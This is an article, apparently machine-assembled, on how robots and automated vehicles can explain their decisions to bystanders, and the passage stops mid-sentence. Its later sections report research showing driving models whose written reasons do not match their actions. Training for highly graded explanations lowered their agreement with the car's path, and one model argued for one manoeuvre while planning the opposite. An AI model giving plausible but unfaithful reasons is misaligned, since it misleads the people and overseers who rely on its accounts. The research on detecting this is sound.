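# Explaining the Decisions of Robots and Automated Vehicles to Bystanders

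## Bystanders and the machines they meet

A pedestrian waits to cross a street with no traffic light. A car with nobody in the driver's seat approaches and begins to slow about forty metres away. It may be slowing for the pedestrian, for a parked van farther on, or for a turn. A car at 30 kilometres an hour covers forty metres in just under five seconds, so the pedestrian has little more than that to judge why it is slowing.

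Making a machine's decisions understandable to people in that position is a field of its own, drawing on robotics, traffic psychology and interface design. It covers automated vehicles (AVs), which are road vehicles that drive themselves for all or part of a trip without a person watching the road. It also covers delivery robots on pavements, cleaning robots in stations and airports and, to a lesser extent, drones. Researchers and designers try to find out what people near these machines need to know, get that information accurately from the software, and convey it through movement or a signal that a stranger will understand.

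### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander is a person who happens to share a space with a machine but neither uses nor controls it. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) long neglected bystanders because they did most of their studies in laboratories, where everyone present had agreed to meet the robot. *The Forgotten in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten et al., 2020), a call for papers, proposed the name "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs. It distinguishes them from users because they "do not deliberately seek an interaction with a robot" and are near one by coincidence.

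Being a bystander is a temporary role. Someone who takes a pizza out of a delivery robot is a user, but becomes a bystander when they step around a different robot on the way home. Cyclists and drivers of ordinary cars are also bystanders when they share a road with an automated vehicle.

Most of what engineers know about explaining automated systems comes from work with other groups, whose circumstances differ a good deal.

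| | Consent | Training | Time available | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ordered the ride and accepted the terms | Little, but an app and a screen give instructions | The whole trip | Can call support or end the ride |
| Operator | Took the job | The employer trains and vets them | Seconds to minutes for each request | Can advise the machine, and in some companies move it |
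| Engineer | Builds the system | Expert | Days or weeks with recorded data | Can change the software |
| Bystander | Nobody asked them | None | Often a few seconds | Only through their own movement |

Bystanders have some influence over the machines they meet. A pedestrian who steps into the road will normally make an AV brake, but this is risky and works only if the car has detected the pedestrian. Bystanders also have no obligation to help the machine. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "non-obligated participants", unlike collaborators in a factory or laboratory, who share a task with the robot and have an established working relationship with it.

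Bystanders' lack of training matters most for design. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analysed six hours of video of two cleaning-robot systems at work in a large European airport. Travellers there typically meet a given robot once and know nothing about that particular machine, so they have to rely on ordinary competence and general expectations about how things move. A coloured light that people must learn to interpret is therefore of little use to a traveller hurrying to a gate.

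### How the machine decides

An AV or a delivery robot repeats roughly the same steps many times a second. The first is sensing, in which cameras, radar and often lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light, record the surroundings. Software then recognises objects in those recordings, identifying one cluster of points as a person and another as a van. In the prediction step, the software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. It might assign a high probability to a pedestrian staying on the kerb and a lower one to their stepping off. In the planning step, it compares possible paths and speeds and selects a combination that makes progress, obeys the traffic rules and keeps a safe distance from the predicted positions of everything else. The brakes and steering carry out the plan, and the cycle begins again with fresh data. In some newer systems, a single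 neural network does several of these steps at once, which makes them harder to separate.

Things can go wrong at every step. Yu and colleagues point to sensor noise and inaccurate machine-learning models, and give the example of a puddle with leaves in it, whose reflections are hard for computer vision to interpret. Brown and colleagues stress that prediction is also difficult because people adjust to the robot while it adjusts to them, so a forecast of where someone will walk can become wrong because the robot acted on it. In a dense crowd, a robot may freeze because it finds no path that keeps enough distance from everyone.

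A bystander who sees a car slow down cannot tell why. The software may have correctly detected a pedestrian, mistaken a puddle for an obstacle, made a cautious forecast or planned a turn. In September 2022 a delivery robot hesitated in front of police tape and then drove under it into a crime scene. Yu and colleagues cite the incident because it confused onlookers and spread widely on social media. Nobody on the pavement could tell whether the cameras had missed the tape, the software had detected it and classed it as harmless, or a person somewhere had told the robot to go on.

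That last possibility is real, because companies employ remote staff to help their machines. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote workers answer specific questions a car's driving system sends when it needs information, and do not watch the cars continuously. The system can use the advice or reject it. In February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and only a US-based team that deals with crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

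Other companies give their remote staff different powers. Senator Edward J. Markey, a critic of the industry, questioned seven AV companies in February 2026, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, sets out their answers. Tesla wrote that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. They also assured him that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The explanation for a car's behavior can therefore involve a person in another city or country, whom bystanders can neither see nor question.

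### Transparency, legibility, predictability and explanation

These four words name different properties, and a machine can have one without the others, though writers on the subject often use them interchangeably.

Transparency is how much of a machine's internal state people can see. Yu and colleagues applied the idea literally in a prototype delivery robot, which has a pair of lenses, like binoculars, that flip open when the robot is supposed to be uncertain. A passer-by who bends down to look through them sees the robot's view of the scene, with a coloured overlay on the object it cannot identify. From the picture alone, the passer-by would not know why the robot does not just drive round the object.

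Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a machine's goal from its movement so far, and roboticists can express it as a probability. Suppose a cleaning robot is crossing an airport hall towards the left-hand of two corridors. If it curves left early, travellers can tell within a few steps which corridor it is heading for. If it keeps to the middle until the last moment, they have to guess, and some will guess wrong and walk into its path.

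Predictability is how closely a machine's movement matches what an observer who already knows its goal expects. A member of the cleaning staff who sent the robot to the left corridor expects it to take the shortest route, so the early curve may look like a fault to them, even though it helps everyone else. Bystanders seldom know a machine's goal, so in an open hall legibility usually helps them more than predictability. Predictability matters more on a road, because people can see from the lanes and stop lines where a car ought to go. A pedestrian at a red light, for example, will expect a car to brake steadily up to the line.

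An explanation gives the reason a machine did one thing rather than another. For example, if an automated vehicle stays stopped after the light turns green, a message on its side that reads "ambulance coming from the left" explains why it hasn't moved. The message "waiting" would only describe the car's state. A clear explanation can still be false, as this one would be if something other than the ambulance kept the car from moving.

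### What a visible driver used to supply

Pedestrians lose only some of the information they rely on when a car has no driver. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) note in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* that most of it comes from the vehicle's movement, such as slowing, stopping or edging forward. They add that these cues largely carried over in early "ghost driver" trials, in which researchers hid the person at the wheel so that the car appeared to drive itself.

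Without a human driver, a car lacks the social signals that people use to settle doubtful cases. A driver can make eye contact to show a pedestrian that they have been noticed, or wave them across when the car's movement doesn't make clear that it is giving way. Tran and colleagues say these signals also support familiarity, acceptance and trust. Without them, small ambiguities can last. Brown and colleagues describe a "halting problem" seen in videos of self-driving cars in traffic. A car stops for no visible reason, other drivers cannot tell whether it is giving way, and it starts to move just as one of them does. Two human drivers would normally resolve this with a gesture.

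People can also ask a human driver whether a van is about to move, and after a minor collision they can demand the driver's name and insurance number. A courier on foot will step into a doorway to let a wheelchair user pass, or apologise for not doing so. A robotaxi often has nobody in it, and if there is a passenger, they probably know no more about the car's next move than a pedestrian does. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to regulatory data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

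### From a patent to public fleets

Google engineers were working on a substitute for the driver's signals well before driverless cars were in public service. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a US patent with a priority date of 27 September 2012, was filed on 3 December 2013 and granted on 10 February 2015. In the patented method, sensors detect a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross, the car's computer determines the right response, such as slowing or stopping, and the car notifies the pedestrian through an electronic sign, lights, a loudspeaker or a physical signalling device. The notification covers what the car is doing or is about to do but not why, so in the terms above it conveys intent but is not an explanation.

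Tran and colleagues call this the first known patent for an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any light, display, sound or projection that a vehicle or robot uses to communicate with people outside it. Academic interest came later. In their review of 620 publications, the yearly count is negligible before 2017, climbs steeply from 2018 and stays at around 90 to 100 from 2019 to 2024. They also note that on 18 March 2018, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, became the first person known to have died after being hit by a self-driving test car. The causes were technical and procedural, so the crash is weak evidence that a better external signal would have saved the victim, but it did show how much was at stake when such vehicles shared streets with pedestrians.

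For much of this period, researchers had to imitate driverless vehicles to study them, but in a growing number of cities they no longer need to. By late October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next" (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company's fleet had grown from 3,000 cars in February to roughly 4,000, which together gave more than half a million paid rides a week. The reported plan would multiply the fleet by five in about 14 months. In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, its busiest month there so far according to Hubbard.

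Fleets of sidewalk delivery robots are similar in size but attract less attention. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company has more than 3,000 robots in about 300 places across eight countries, including over 65 US university campuses. Its competitor Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 robots in the United States and has expanded to eight large cities, according to 商傳媒's *Serve結盟Grubhub擴大機器人外送版圖 進駐八大美國城市* (2026, in Chinese).

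Companies count their users' rides and deliveries, but nobody publishes a count of the bystanders who waited at a kerb for an automated car or stepped aside for a delivery robot. The closest figure comes from Starship Technologies, whose robots cross a road more than 125,000 times a day. Such encounters are becoming possible in more places. In early December 2026, Serve's robots began deliveries in three more Chicago neighbourhoods, Greater Grand Crossing, Chatham and West Chesterfield, which together have more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

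## Working out what a bystander needs to know

Before designers choose a lamp, a sound or a way of braking, they have to settle what people nearby need to find out. Most of it comes down to five questions:

- Is a machine in control?
- Has it noticed me?
- What will it do next?
- Why is it doing that?
- Who answers for it?

What a bystander needs to know depends on the situation. Someone about to step in front of a moving car mainly needs to know what the car will do next. If a delivery robot has just knocked over someone's bicycle, that person mainly wants to know who owns the robot.

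Pedestrians who know that a machine is driving can watch the car's speed instead of searching for eye contact, but this knowledge can also make them careless. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street full of automated cars, and counted a serious conflict whenever a car reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the person had left it. In the nearer lane, participants who trusted automated vehicles more had more of these conflicts, while those who knew more about external displays had fewer. These are correlations among young, highly educated volunteers, but they suggest that labelling a car as automated does little for people who don't know how such cars behave.

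Tran and colleagues report that reviews of the field recommend that driverless cars at least replace eye contact, so that pedestrians feel acknowledged. Yet in many of the underlying experiments, people rank knowing the car's intention above knowing that it has detected them. That makes sense for a single approaching car, which can detect a pedestrian and still drive on. Detection matters more once a car has stopped for a reason other than the pedestrian. A car waiting behind a parked van may set off when the van leaves, so a pedestrian walking in front of it depends on the software having detected them.

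### The time budget

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second) takes 2.9 seconds to reach a pedestrian 40 metres away if it does not slow down. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second also takes 2.9 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. A pedestrian who immediately steps off the kerb clears the lane just as the car arrives, so one who first spends a second reading a message would still be in its path.

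The same sum works for any street:

time left to read and decide = (distance ÷ car's speed) − (lane width ÷ walking speed) − safety margin

Ye and colleagues use 1.5 seconds as the limit for a serious conflict. With that margin, the pedestrian has to set off while the car is still about 61 metres away. Each second the pedestrian spends reading adds 14 metres to that distance. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres a second needs 4.4 seconds just to cross the lane.

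Braking gives the pedestrian more time, but they have to recognise that the car is braking. A car that brakes evenly to a stop over those 40 metres averages half its initial speed, so it takes 5.8 seconds instead of 2.9. After the first second, however, it is only about 1.2 metres behind where it would have been without braking, which is hard to see from the front. At this point, it would help the pedestrian to know what the car will do next. An explanation in words, such as "slowing for a delivery van ahead", would take up most of the available time and still not tell them whether the car is going to stop.

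People beside a robot that stands still for 30 seconds have time to read a reason. Even at a slow two words a second, a ten-word sentence takes five seconds. But people may not spend all the available time reading. When Yu and colleagues put their robot with flip-open lenses on the street, most of the passers-by who noticed it looked without slowing down. A sentence on a stationary robot should therefore be short enough to read while walking past, with further detail only for people who stop.

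The table applies this reasoning to other settings. The times are rough, and those for the approaching robot are based on a gap of ten metres and a speed of about walking pace.

| Setting | Time available | What people most need to know | An answer they could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car approaching at 50 km/h, 40 m away | Under 3 seconds | What it will do next | Clear braking, at most one simple signal |
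| Car stopped near a crossing for no visible reason | A few seconds | Whether it has noticed them and will stay put | Standing firmly still, perhaps with a signal that it is waiting |
| Delivery robot coming the other way on a pavement | About 4 seconds | What it will do next | An early, obvious change of path |
| Robot blocking a pavement for 30 seconds | Long enough for a sentence | Why it has stopped, whether it will move, whom to call | A short reason and a contact |
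| Robot working in a square all week | Minutes, over several days | Why it is there, who runs it, what it records | A label on the robot or a notice nearby |
| After a collision | Minutes to months | Who answers for it and why it happened | A name, a contact and a record of the event |

### Frameworks made for other people

Designers can use existing frameworks to sort what an explanation might include, but two of the best known come from military research and assume that the person receiving the explanation works with the machine.

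*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Jessie Chen and colleagues, US Army Research Laboratory, 2014) sets out three levels of information for people who supervise robots and software agents. The levels are modelled on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of how people perceive a situation, understand it and predict how it will develop. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and intended actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, and level 3 covers its predictions and how uncertain they are. If an operator is supervising several unmanned vehicles and one proposes a detour, level 1 shows the new route, level 2 the flooded road that prompted it, and level 3 the expected arrival time and the risk of further delay. With all three, the operator can judge whether to approve the detour.

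A pedestrian has nothing to approve, so they need the intended action from level 1 and, from level 3, only what will happen in the next few seconds. The reasoning in level 2 can come later or be left out. A stated uncertainty does not help them much either, because a person at a kerb cannot act on "80 per cent likely to stop". The framework also has no obvious place for whether the machine has noticed this particular person, or for who operates it.

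In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory divided the subject differently, into what a robot conveys about itself and what it conveys about its understanding of the human. The first half of his model covers the robot's purpose, its current task, how it analyses information, and the limits its surroundings impose. The second half covers how the robot and human divide the work and the human's state, such as tiredness or overload.

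Some of this applies well to a delivery robot on a pavement. "Delivering food" is a short and useful statement of purpose, and a turn signal conveys the current task. Someone trying to get past has no use for an explanation of how the robot analyses its camera images. They share no job with the robot, so there is no division of work to explain, and the only relevant information about the person's state is whether the robot has detected them. Lyons's model can at least include that fact, but it too leaves out accountability, which a teammate does not need explained because they already know who runs the robot.

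Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, transfers more easily because it deals with how people generally explain things to one another. Its best-known finding is that people usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, and they expect one or two causes that account for the difference rather than the full chain of events.

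Explaining a decision to bystanders is difficult because each may be comparing it with a different alternative. Suppose a robotaxi stops ten metres short of a junction while the light is green. The driver behind wonders why it didn't go on. A pedestrian may wonder why it didn't stop at the line, and a cyclist why it didn't pull over to the kerb. A sign reading "Ambulance approaching" answers the driver's question but not necessarily the other two. Someone explaining a decision in conversation can ask which alternative the listener has in mind, but the designer of a sign on a car has to guess the most common one. That guess is safest where road rules give everyone the same expectation.

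Many models of explanation also neglect bystanders who have never met such a machine, because they start when someone notices an anomaly. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, object that a person with no idea what a robot should do cannot recognise when it is doing something odd. They propose that a robot treat everyone as a novice and begin by explaining its role, its purpose and what it can and cannot do. That works for a robot in a library, their main example, but few people on a pavement will wait for an introduction, so a robot there has to convey most of this through its shape and markings. Papagni and Koeszegi also regard an explanation as successful when both sides come to find it plausible, which may take several exchanges. A bystander usually gets only one message and no chance to question it, so plausibility alone is too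 weak a standard, since a plausible reason can be false.

### Describing the car or instructing the pedestrian

The longest-running dispute about message content is over whose point of view a message should take. An allocentric message describes the machine's state or intent, such as "stopping", while an egocentric message tells the bystander what to do, such as "walk". Message content is also the most studied feature of external interfaces, with 89 papers in the review by Tran and colleagues.

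Participants in experiments often prefer instructions. In *External human-machine interfaces*, Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) showed 103 students in Delft still photographs of a car with a message on its bumper. The students answered yes or no to the statement "I can cross" as quickly as possible, in some trials while remembering a string of digits. The researchers scored each message's clarity from 0, if the answers were evenly split, to 100, if everyone gave the same answer. Participants rated WALK and DON'T WALK as clearer than the other messages, and they decided faster and more uniformly than they did for BRAKING or STOP.

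A person who reads "braking" has to work out what the car will do and then what that means for them, while a person who reads "walk" can skip both steps. Part of the gap in this experiment may also come from the wording, because a braking car won't necessarily stop. The *Survey on eHMI concepts* (2019) used the stronger phrase "will stop", and "walk" in green letters still drew the most yes answers. Its conclusion calls this a dilemma, because written instructions also raise problems of liability, legibility and technical feasibility.

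Words that can be read from either the bystander's or the vehicle's point of view are the worst choice. Most of the Delft students stayed put when they saw STOP, which means they took it as an order. Eisma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which most people thought the same word meant the car was stopping, and said they could cross.

Despite these preferences, the reviews that Tran and colleagues compared mostly advise designers to state the vehicle's intent and leave the decision to the pedestrian. One reason is that an instruction such as "Walk" may suit an adult at the kerb but not a child behind a parked car who can also read it. Conflicting messages also become a larger problem in crowds. In addition, a pedestrian who follows the instruction could be hit by traffic in the other lane, which the car does not control.

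Ye and colleagues tested the case of the other lane directly, with participants facing two streams of automated cars moving at 14.4 km/h, only one of which gave way. The cars in each lane had no display, a display that described the car, or a display that instructed the pedestrian. When only the cars in the nearer lane had displays, instructions worked well by the usual measures. People waited an average of 7.6 seconds before crossing with instructions, compared with 8.9 seconds with descriptions and 11.7 seconds with no display, and they rated instructions as more useful.

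The results changed when only the cars in the far lane had displays and gave way, while the near cars kept going. An instruction then misled 24 of the 45 participants (53.3 per cent), and a description of the far car's state misled five (11.1 per cent). Participants counted as misled if they looked at the near cars and waited for less time than people normally did when the far cars had no display.

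Descriptions are not always safer than instructions. When the near cars gave way but the far cars did not, and both lanes had displays, descriptions on the near cars misled 29 to 31 per cent of participants, while instructions misled only about 4 per cent. When the far cars had no display, instructions were again more misleading, at 42.2 per cent against 15.6 per cent for descriptions. The advantage of a description is that it claims less. A car can report that it is stopping using only data about itself, but to tell someone to walk it would also need data showing that every other vehicle is stopping.

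An instruction also answers none of the five questions, because it gives the pedestrian a conclusion without the information they would need to check it. The most defensible choice is therefore to describe the car's action in words as close as possible to the decision the pedestrian has to make, such as "stopping" rather than "braking", and to show the description only when the car is committed to that action. People will take slightly longer to interpret a description than an order, but the extra time is reasonable when the order could be wrong.

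### What people try to work out on the street

Road experiments give participants one task, crossing, so the results reveal little about what people wonder when they have no set task. Observations of robots in public places provide some of that information.

*Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) reports a study of two wheeled rubbish bins that hidden operators steered around Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan, over two weeks in the autumn of 2022. The researchers deliberately put up no signs. They recorded 274 interactions and interviewed 65 individuals or groups afterwards. At first some people were not sure that a machine was moving at all, and one thought the wind was moving the bin. Once they were sure, many wanted to know who had put the bins there and why. In one recording, a girl asks a man standing beside a bin, "Whose trashcans are those?" People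 wondered whether the robots were a joke, an art project, a student experiment or a new city service.

Who people thought was responsible for the robot bins affected how they behaved. Someone who believes a bin belongs to the city will put rubbish in it, while someone who suspects surveillance may avoid it or even damage it. One man asked passers-by who was responsible, then pulled a bin over. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras, and many asked whether they were recording and who could see the footage. Hardly anyone asked how the robots worked. Bu and colleagues conclude that people usually make sense of why a robot is there before making sense of its movements, and that designers often overlook this.

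People also read meaning into movements that had none. They asked a robotic bin whether it wanted their rubbish and took its wobble on uneven ground as a yes. When one bin bumped another to free it, a girl thought they were fighting. People will therefore draw conclusions from what a robot does in public, whether or not its designers meant to communicate anything, and some of those conclusions will be wrong.

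The interviews probably understate hostility, because people who disliked the robots tended to leave or refuse an interview. Many of those who were interviewed were sitting at café tables with time to talk, and the bins offered them a service, so they were potential users as well as bystanders. Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti filmed pedestrians meeting food delivery robots and found that passers-by continuously adjust their paths to what the robot does. By contrast with the café customers, a person hurrying along a pavement first needs to know what the robot will do next, and may never ask who owns it.

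Ethnographers have also observed more than three hundred chance encounters between people and robots in an outdoor public space. They used breaching experiments, in which a researcher breaks an unspoken rule of behaviour to reveal it, and analysed the categories that people used to make sense of the robots. These categories matter for design because people expect different things of each. They expect a vehicle to keep to its side and a toy to respond when they tease it, so a robot that looks like one and behaves like the other will confuse them before it has displayed any message. Questions about who owns the robot need a different solution, such as a visible name and contact details on the machine.

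### Describing the place before the robot arrives

Designers can anticipate many of these questions by studying a place before a robot enters it. In *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves present the Making Space framework for doing this. They adapted it from the work of the urban sociologist William H. Whyte, who filmed how people used plazas and street corners. They illustrated it with their own field studies of delivery robots and self-driving shuttle buses. The framework describes a place under four headings.

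*Localism* is how well a robot fits the identity and customs of a place. Swedish shuttle buses carry nicknames that local people suggested, and Finnish supermarkets have painted waiting areas for delivery robots. These details help show that a robot belongs there and roughly what it is for.

*Environments* covers the physical surroundings, including kerbs, weather, plants and loose objects. Grass at the edge of one shuttle route repeatedly made the buses stop, until the safety drivers began carrying clippers. To people outside, the buses seemed to stop for no reason. A designer who walks the route beforehand and lists such spots can predict where people will ask why the machine has stopped, and may be able to remove the cause instead of explaining it.

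*Activities* are the things people do in a place, whether daily, on special occasions or spontaneously. A campus path may be almost empty during lectures and packed between them, so a robot there would have time to explain itself in a sentence during lectures but barely enough time for a turn signal between them.

*Sociability* concerns how people treat the robot and one another. Some people lift a robot out of the snow, while others step into its path to test it. A window cleaner kicked a robot that slowed down as it passed. Where this happens, a designer has to allow for people who come close on purpose and decide what these people should know about touching or helping the robot.

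Pelikan and colleagues suggest using the framework in workshops with residents, accessibility advocates and traffic planners before a robot arrives. A group could go through the headings for a particular street and note, for each likely encounter, which of the five questions would arise and how many seconds a person would have. The evidence for the framework is informal so far. Pelikan and colleagues have used it in teaching and in talks with companies, but have not compared robots designed with and without it. Using the framework can also lead a group to conclude that a machine should stay away at certain times. Near one school, self-driving buses kept blocking the road while parents dropped off their children, and the parents honked at them. The operators changed the timetable so that the buses started after the morning rush.

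## Extracting a true reason from the decision system

A sign on a robotaxi that reads "stopping for pedestrian" is true only if the software chose to stop because of the pedestrian. Bystanders cannot check this from the street, so the reason has to come from the decision system, and it is much easier to extract from some systems than from others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason actually caused the decision. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the written reasoning of language models, uses a stricter yes-or-no definition, under which reasoning is faithful if the process it describes produced the answer and unfaithful if the answer came from something the reasoning leaves out. Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they usually change one thing and see what else changes.

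### Planners that score their options

The simplest case is a planner that lists possible paths, gives each one penalties for risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest total. Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb and a van is parked at the roadside. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Scene | Proceed | Slow | Stop | Decision |
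|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Stop |
| Without the pedestrian | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | Proceed |
| Without the parked van | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | Stop |

To find the reason for the stop, the software removes one object at a time from its description of the scene and scores the possible actions again. Each result is a counterfactual, a statement of what the car would have done if one fact had been different. The car would have proceeded without the pedestrian but would still have stopped without the van, so the pedestrian is the reason to report.

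The van added 1.0 to the cost of proceeding, so a method that listed everything that raised that cost would include it. A sign blaming the van would be a false explanation of the stop, even though it would sound plausible to anyone on the pavement.

Removing one object at a time fails when either of two causes would be enough to produce the decision. If two pedestrians cross side by side, the car still stops when the software removes either one, so the test finds no reason. The software then has to remove objects in pairs or larger groups, which takes more calculation because ten objects form 45 pairs.

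Real planners hold the information that such a method needs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal steps of three rule-based planners in simulation without altering their calculations. One of these planners generates candidate paths, discards those that fail safety and progress checks, scores the rest and selects one. The researchers removed programming details such as loop counters and sorted what remained into the scene, the active constraint, the candidates and the decision. They wrote a concise version of each record, which gives the planner's decision, and a detailed version, which adds why the planner rejected the alternatives.

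The planner's record comes from the same calculation that chose the path, so it cannot be an explanation made up afterwards. The record can still be wrong about the world if, for example, the vision software mistakes a puddle for an obstacle and the planner then lists an obstacle.

Gao and colleagues then used the records to train a neural network that writes a reason and then a path. With three cameras, training on detailed reasons cut the network's average position error over three seconds by 45 per cent, compared with training on paths alone. The reasons therefore helped the network plan, but the planner's guarantee does not apply to it, because the network has learned to produce similar text and may choose its path in some other way.

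### Causal models of a robot's choices

Removing an object can change other things too. If a parked van hides part of the pavement, taking it away also changes which people the car can see. A causal model deals with this by recording which quantities affect which others.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024), in *Towards Explainable Proactive Robot Interactions for Groups of People in Unstructured Environments*, built such a model for a social robot that decides whom to greet. The robot's camera software estimates how far away each person is and how directly they are facing the robot, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines the two into an engagement score:

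engagement = mutual gaze ÷ distance in metres, up to a maximum of 1

Someone looking straight at the robot from two metres away has an engagement score of 0.5. To test whether distance mattered, the software changes it to four metres, and engagement falls to 0.25. Gaze stays the same because distance does not affect it in the model. The software then runs the robot's own decision rules on the new values. It reports distance as a reason only if every value beyond some threshold would have changed the decision. "Because the person was less than 3 metres away" therefore also implies that the robot would have acted differently at three metres or more.

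General-purpose tools such as LIME, which estimates each input's importance by sampling many altered versions of the inputs, don't trace effects in this way. They can test combinations that could never occur, such as a high engagement score for someone whose back is turned.

Love and colleagues tried the method in an office hallway, using a camera in place of the robot. In one scene the system chose to greet person C, and the software found eleven reasons. For instance, the robot was not busy, C was facing it, and C was more than 1.25 metres away. If C had been any closer, the robot would have treated C as someone it was already talking to. All eleven reasons were valid, because changing any one of them would have changed the decision. Asking "why not person A?" reduced the list to two.

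A robot can also save its reasons for later. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a social robot that stores the factors behind each behaviour when the behaviour begins, and selects from them when someone asks a question. In an online study, 97 people watched videos of six surprising robot behaviours. A spoken reason made five of the behaviours easier to understand, all except the most understandable one. In a separate study with the robot, however, participants hesitated to ask for explanations even though the researchers had told them to, so a robot that waits for strangers to ask may never explain anything.

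### Heat maps and their limits

Some neural networks turn camera images into a steering angle without producing a list of options or named objects in between. Engineers often inspect these networks with a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the output. One way to make a heat map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again, measure how much the steering angle changes, and repeat across the whole image. Another is to calculate how sensitive the angle is to each pixel.

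The result shows where the network was sensitive but not what it recognised there. A bright patch over a pedestrian at the kerb may reflect the person, the kerb behind them or the end of the crossing's stripes. Covering part of the image with a grey square also produces an image unlike any in the training data, so the square itself may change the steering. An engineer can investigate these possibilities using recorded video, but a pedestrian shown a coloured picture on the side of a car could not.

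Networks built on language models have a similar measure called attention, the weight a network gives to each part of its input. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In the final layer of one model, the planning stage gave 19 per cent of its attention to the written reasoning, 27 per cent to text about the car's speed, past movement and route, and less than 2 per cent to the camera images.

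The 19 per cent does not establish that the reasoning helped shape the path. When the researchers took a closely related model and replaced the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score only fell from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A network can evidently give a good deal of attention to text that has almost no influence on what it does, so neither attention nor a heat map is enough to establish a cause.

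### Driving models that write out their reasons

Vision-language-action models, the newest kind of system, take in images and text and output both words and movement. They seem to remove the problem because they produce an explanation in plain language every time they plan.

The best-studied family is Alpamayo, from the chipmaker Nvidia. The version in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes in camera images and a record of the car's recent movement. It writes a short "Chain of Causation" that links a driving decision to its causes, for example slowing down because of a speed bump ahead. A separate path generator sets out the car's path as 64 points, one for each tenth of a second. The whole cycle took 99 milliseconds in road tests, which is fast enough to steer a real car.

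The model learns from explanations that Nvidia compiled for 700,000 video segments. Annotators pick from a fixed list of decisions, such as yielding or changing lane, and can cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. This stops them from explaining a car's braking by something that happened later. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest.

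These rules make the explanations specific, but each explanation is still an outsider's account of why a driver acted. A model trained on them learns to describe the scene as a well-informed observer would, which may not reflect what determines the model's own path. Gao and colleagues consider this mismatch the underlying cause of the problem.

Further training can make a model's explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car will do. Nvidia rewarded a small version of the model for explanations that another AI model graded highly. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for agreement between explanation and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When Nvidia added a reward for agreement, the agreement score rose to 0.85 and the grade stayed at 4.5.

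The model's design also makes a false reason possible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how Alpamayo's path generator uses the images and the car's past movement as well as the written reason. It can therefore choose a path from the images alone, without the written reason affecting the choice. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. They compared 200 samples from Alpamayo before and after further training and found that the paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

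Song and colleagues showed that a driving model can give a fluent but false reason for its plan. They mirrored the record of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and changed nothing else. In every sample they inspected, the model still wrote a correct argument for the original manoeuvre, such as a left turn, but then planned the opposite one. They also trained a version without camera input or written reasoning, and it planned as well as the full model, apparently by extending the car's recent movement.

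### Changing the stated cause

The basic test of a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes. In the three-path example, "stopping for the pedestrian" passes because the car proceeds once the pedestrian is gone, but "stopping for the parked van" fails because the car stops with or without the van. Foutter and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lane because of a fallen tree. If the tree is the real reason, the car should go straight on when researchers erase the tree from the image.

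Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, carried out the most direct tests so far, on two versions of Alpamayo and two other research models, AutoVLA and ORION. In one experiment they kept the images fixed and rewrote the model's reasoning so that it gave a different decision. Any rewording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase:

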